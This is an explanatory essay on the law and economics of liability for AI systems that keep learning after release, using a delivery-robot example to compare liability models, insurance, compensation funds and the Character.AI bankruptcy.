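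The maker can also change the software. A minimum passing distance would cut the expected cost of injuries to about 1,300 euros, so a maker that pays for injuries has good reason to add one. Even without monitoring, the fleet would then benefit society by up to 2,700 euros a year, before subtracting the cost of programming and slower deliveries. The grocer can't achieve as good a result by itself. This is a strong argument for putting at least some of the liability on the maker.

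*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that, in general, when several parties can each reduce harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. In its example, the designer of an agent's memory currently tends to escape liability for an error the memory caused, while the person who approved the agent's last step does not.

### Models built for AI and robots

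Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule meant to give everyone a reason to prevent accidents. A careless operator or victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the maker pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. Their model measures society's gain as

S = V_O(w) + V_V(z) − (wz ÷ r) × p(x, y) × L − wx − zy − r

Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, and *z* is how much the victim does something that exposes them to it, such as walking. V_O and V_V are what these activities are worth to the operator and the victim. Each time, the operator spends *x* on care and the victim spends *y*. The maker spends *r* on research. *L* is the loss from an accident, and *p* is the accident's probability before allowing for research. The formula divides by *r*, so doubling research spending halves the expected harm.

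Guerra and colleagues prove that their rule leads operators and victims to take the right amount of care and the maker to do the right amount of research. But careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they use their robots too much. A fee for each use corrects this. If the grocer's fleet makes 100 trips a day, about 7 cents a trip would cover the 2,400 euros of injuries a year that remain with monitoring. Guerra and colleagues put the remaining liability on the maker because it can pass costs on through its prices to customers, who can't easily pass them back. The maker would also have a reason to build robots that record how operators behave, since proof of an operator's carelessness would release the maker from liability.

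In the robot case, this rule would make the careless grocer pay the whole 60,000 euros. The maker, which left out a minimum distance, would pay nothing unless the pedestrian also had an ordinary product liability claim. If most small shops never read their logs, the maker would pay for few accidents and have little reason to improve its robots.

The model also assumes that a human operator has some control, and that once a maker has developed a safer technology, there is no meaningful risk that it will be "forgotten". The second assumption fails for the grocer's robots, which became less safe as they learned. Modelling harmful learning would require an accident probability that can rise over time unless somebody intervenes.

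*The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) examines how two parties' precautions combine. Precautions are substitutes if either is enough, and complements if both are needed. When they are substitutes, splitting the damages equally can give each party too little reason to act. If the maker and the grocer each paid 30,000 euros per injury, monitoring would save the grocer 1,800 euros a year but cost 2,000, so the grocer would not monitor. A minimum distance would still save the maker about 2,300 euros per fleet. Buiten and colleagues would place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, which here is probably the maker, or let the parties bargain to the same result.

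Complements are harder to handle. Suppose monitoring works only if the maker builds a usable alarm and the grocer responds to it. Neither has a reason to act if it expects the other to do nothing. If a court can't tell who failed, even strict liability produces too little care when the two together pay only for the harm done. One solution is to charge each for the whole increase in risk. In an example from Buiten and colleagues, care by both parties cuts the chance of a one-million-euro loss from 5% to 3%. After an accident, each pays (5 − 3) ÷ 5 of the loss, or 400,000 euros. In the robot case, each would pay (10 − 4) ÷ 10 of 60,000 euros, or 36,000 euros. The total of 72,000 euros is more than the pedestrian lost, so a court limited to compensation could not order it.

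In this model the probability of an accident depends on how careful the parties are and never on what the system has learned.

Li and colleagues apply the standard model instead of building a new one. They would make developers and backend operators strictly liable. Frontend operators, such as the grocer, would usually be liable only for fault, unless they had substantial control over a system that could do serious harm. They reject looking for the one operator with the most control, because frontend and backend operators prevent different accidents. The pedestrian would benefit from their proposal, since it would no longer matter whether the ability to send updates makes the robots' maker a backend operator.

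They would limit developers' strict liability to risks that scientific knowledge makes predictable. They argue that liability for other harm would discourage useful work without preventing many accidents, so separate schemes should compensate the victims of that harm. This limit would bring back the argument about whether learned behaviour was foreseeable. They mention that AI systems learn, but the model they apply doesn't include learning.

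*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an AI company that decides how much to spend on accuracy and an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to check the system's answers. Making the expert liable is worthwhile only if it leads to checking. Once the technology is accurate enough, it is better to make the developer liable, so the best rule can change over time. Better technology can do harm if it leads experts to stop checking while checks are still needed. A grocer might likewise stop reading the log after a faultless first month, just as the risk began to rise. The paper's model doesn't cover that case, because the system's accuracy is fixed before the expert uses it.

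None of these four models therefore includes harmful learning after release. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) discusses retraining, but it is a policy proposal without a formal model. It distinguishes data that goes out of date because the world changes from data that people manipulate. The developer would be liable in the first case, and the developer and deployer jointly in the second. The pedestrians fit neither description well, since they changed the data by reacting to the robots but weren't trying to manipulate anything.

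### Does strict liability hold back innovation?

The main objection to strict liability is Ramakrishnan's point about benefits that go to other people, such as the neighbours' 1,000 euros. Buiten and colleagues add that AI is often safer than whatever it replaces, so not using it can also lead to deaths. Start-ups may go bankrupt after one bad accident, or never find investors. Companies may also stop their systems from learning and so lose improvements, including in safety.

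Buiten and colleagues point out that liability can also encourage innovation. It rewards companies for inventing safer designs, and customers may be slow to buy a product whose maker has little reason to make it safe. They quote Gerhard Wagner's argument that protecting businesses from liability amounts to subsidising dangerous activities. If robots benefit the neighbours, the government can subsidise that benefit directly. With a subsidy of 1,000 euros, a strictly liable grocer would run the monitored fleet and earn 600 euros a year, and injured pedestrians would still receive compensation. The subsidy would be hard to set accurately, but abolishing strict liability would reward useful robots even less accurately, because it helps useless ones just as much.

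In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua model products such as self-driving cars. They find that setting liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can leave society better off, even if it reduces research, because it discourages makers from giving their products too much autonomy.

The best evidence comes from medicine, where patenting fell both after lawsuits against a supplier and after laws limited doctors' liability. Vitek, an American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other suppliers pulled back from the implant business. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. In an earlier study, they found that laws limiting doctors' liability led to fewer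 patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment.

The Vitek episode is the more worrying precedent for AI. The developer of a base model may earn very little from each robot that uses it and still be the only company worth suing, so it might refuse to supply robot makers. Patents are a poor measure of whether people are better off. Recent research on AI liability is mostly theoretical, and nobody seems to have measured yet how liability affects innovation by AI companies.

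### When the liable company cannot pay

Character.AI, the defendant in the *Garcia* case, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of substantially all its assets. Investors once valued the company at more than a billion dollars. The winning bid for its app and ongoing business included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

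The families who had sued over deaths and injuries settled earlier in the year for undisclosed sums, as Dupré (2026) reported for Futurism. Someone with a new claim for an old injury is in a much weaker position, because secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first, and the claimant shares whatever remains with the other ordinary creditors. The case is poor evidence that liability destroys AI companies, though, because Character.AI was also spending more on running its service than it earned.

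A bankruptcy sale can also separate a system from the claims against it. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, lists models, training datasets and users' private conversations among the assets for sale. American bankruptcy courts can approve sales that free assets from many existing claims. A buyer might acquire a model that has learned something harmful, while the people it has already hurt could claim only against what remains of the old company. The buyer could still be liable for harm the model does later. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had the right to use the data. The conversations may also be evidence in future lawsuits, so somebody should preserve them securely even if no buyer receives them.

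The risk of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful. If the grocer is strictly liable but has only 30,000 euros to lose, monitoring saves it 1,800 euros a year and costs 2,000, so it runs the fleet unmonitored. Under negligence, monitoring frees it from all liability, which saves it 3,000 euros a year, so it still monitors. A business that can't pay in full may therefore operate more safely under negligence, but the people it injures despite its care receive nothing.

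### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay claims. Parliament's 2020 draft would have required it for operators of high-risk systems, but the new product liability directive doesn't. Li and colleagues consider it debatable whether compulsory insurance is justified for risks this new. Buiten and colleagues warn that insured businesses have less reason to prevent harm. An insurer can correct this by charging the grocer 2,400 euros with monitoring and 6,000 without, before adding its own costs. To do so, it needs to see the monitoring records.

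The right premium is hard to set for a system that learns in the field because, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes, its risk can change significantly over time. An insurer that judged the grocer's robots by their first month would have put expected injury costs at about 1,300 euros a year. By the sixth month the figure was 6,000. Monthly premiums based on near-contacts would solve much of this problem, and the grocer's bill would rise well before anyone got hurt. They wouldn't help if a bad update reached every fleet at once, because a thousand related accidents might ruin an insurer that could absorb many unrelated ones.

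Some insurers have started to exclude AI altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Those would probably not affect the grocer, because its robots steer around people and don't generate content. An exclusion for any use of AI would affect the grocer, which might discover the exclusion only after the accident. If a legislature made insurance compulsory while insurers refused to sell it, the grocer could not legally use the robots.

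In 2025, however, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits systems that drift, provided the assessment measured the relevant kind of performance. For example, an assessment based on the robots' delivery times would have shown improvement even as the robots became more dangerous.

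A compensation fund can pay people who get nothing through liability or insurance. EU countries already have such funds for victims of uninsured drivers, and the product liability directive lets member states use them when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists. A fund could also pay victims of harm that nobody could have foreseen. But if it paid for every injury and charged each fleet the same levy, no grocer would have a financial reason to monitor. A fund is safer if it covers only these gaps and can recover its money from any liable business that can pay.

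### The data that would settle the matter

Insurers will probably have the first useful figures, because they record claims and know how many fleets they cover. They would also need to record the number of trips, whether learning was on, whether anyone monitored the system, and which version was running. Their loss figures would show whether learning raises the risk, and whether monitored fleets are safer by enough to justify the cost of monitoring.

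Claims records would miss injured people who never claim, and even a few of them can change whether a firm runs a harmful system. If only four in five injured pedestrians claimed, a strictly liable grocer would expect to pay 1,920 euros a year instead of 2,400. It would then run the fleet at a profit of 80 euros a year, although society would still lose 400. Hospital records could show how many injuries never lead to claims. Court and bankruptcy records could show how much of each award the victim received and how long it took.

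The EU's new directive also creates a natural experiment, because identical robots come under the old or the new rules depending on their date of sale. If makers set safety limits only on the newer fleets, liability is the likely reason. But a maker that writes a limit for its new robots can send it to the old ones at almost no cost. Both groups would then become safer, and researchers who compared them would wrongly conclude that the directive had no effect. They could avoid this by comparing makers that sell mainly in the EU with makers that sell mainly elsewhere.
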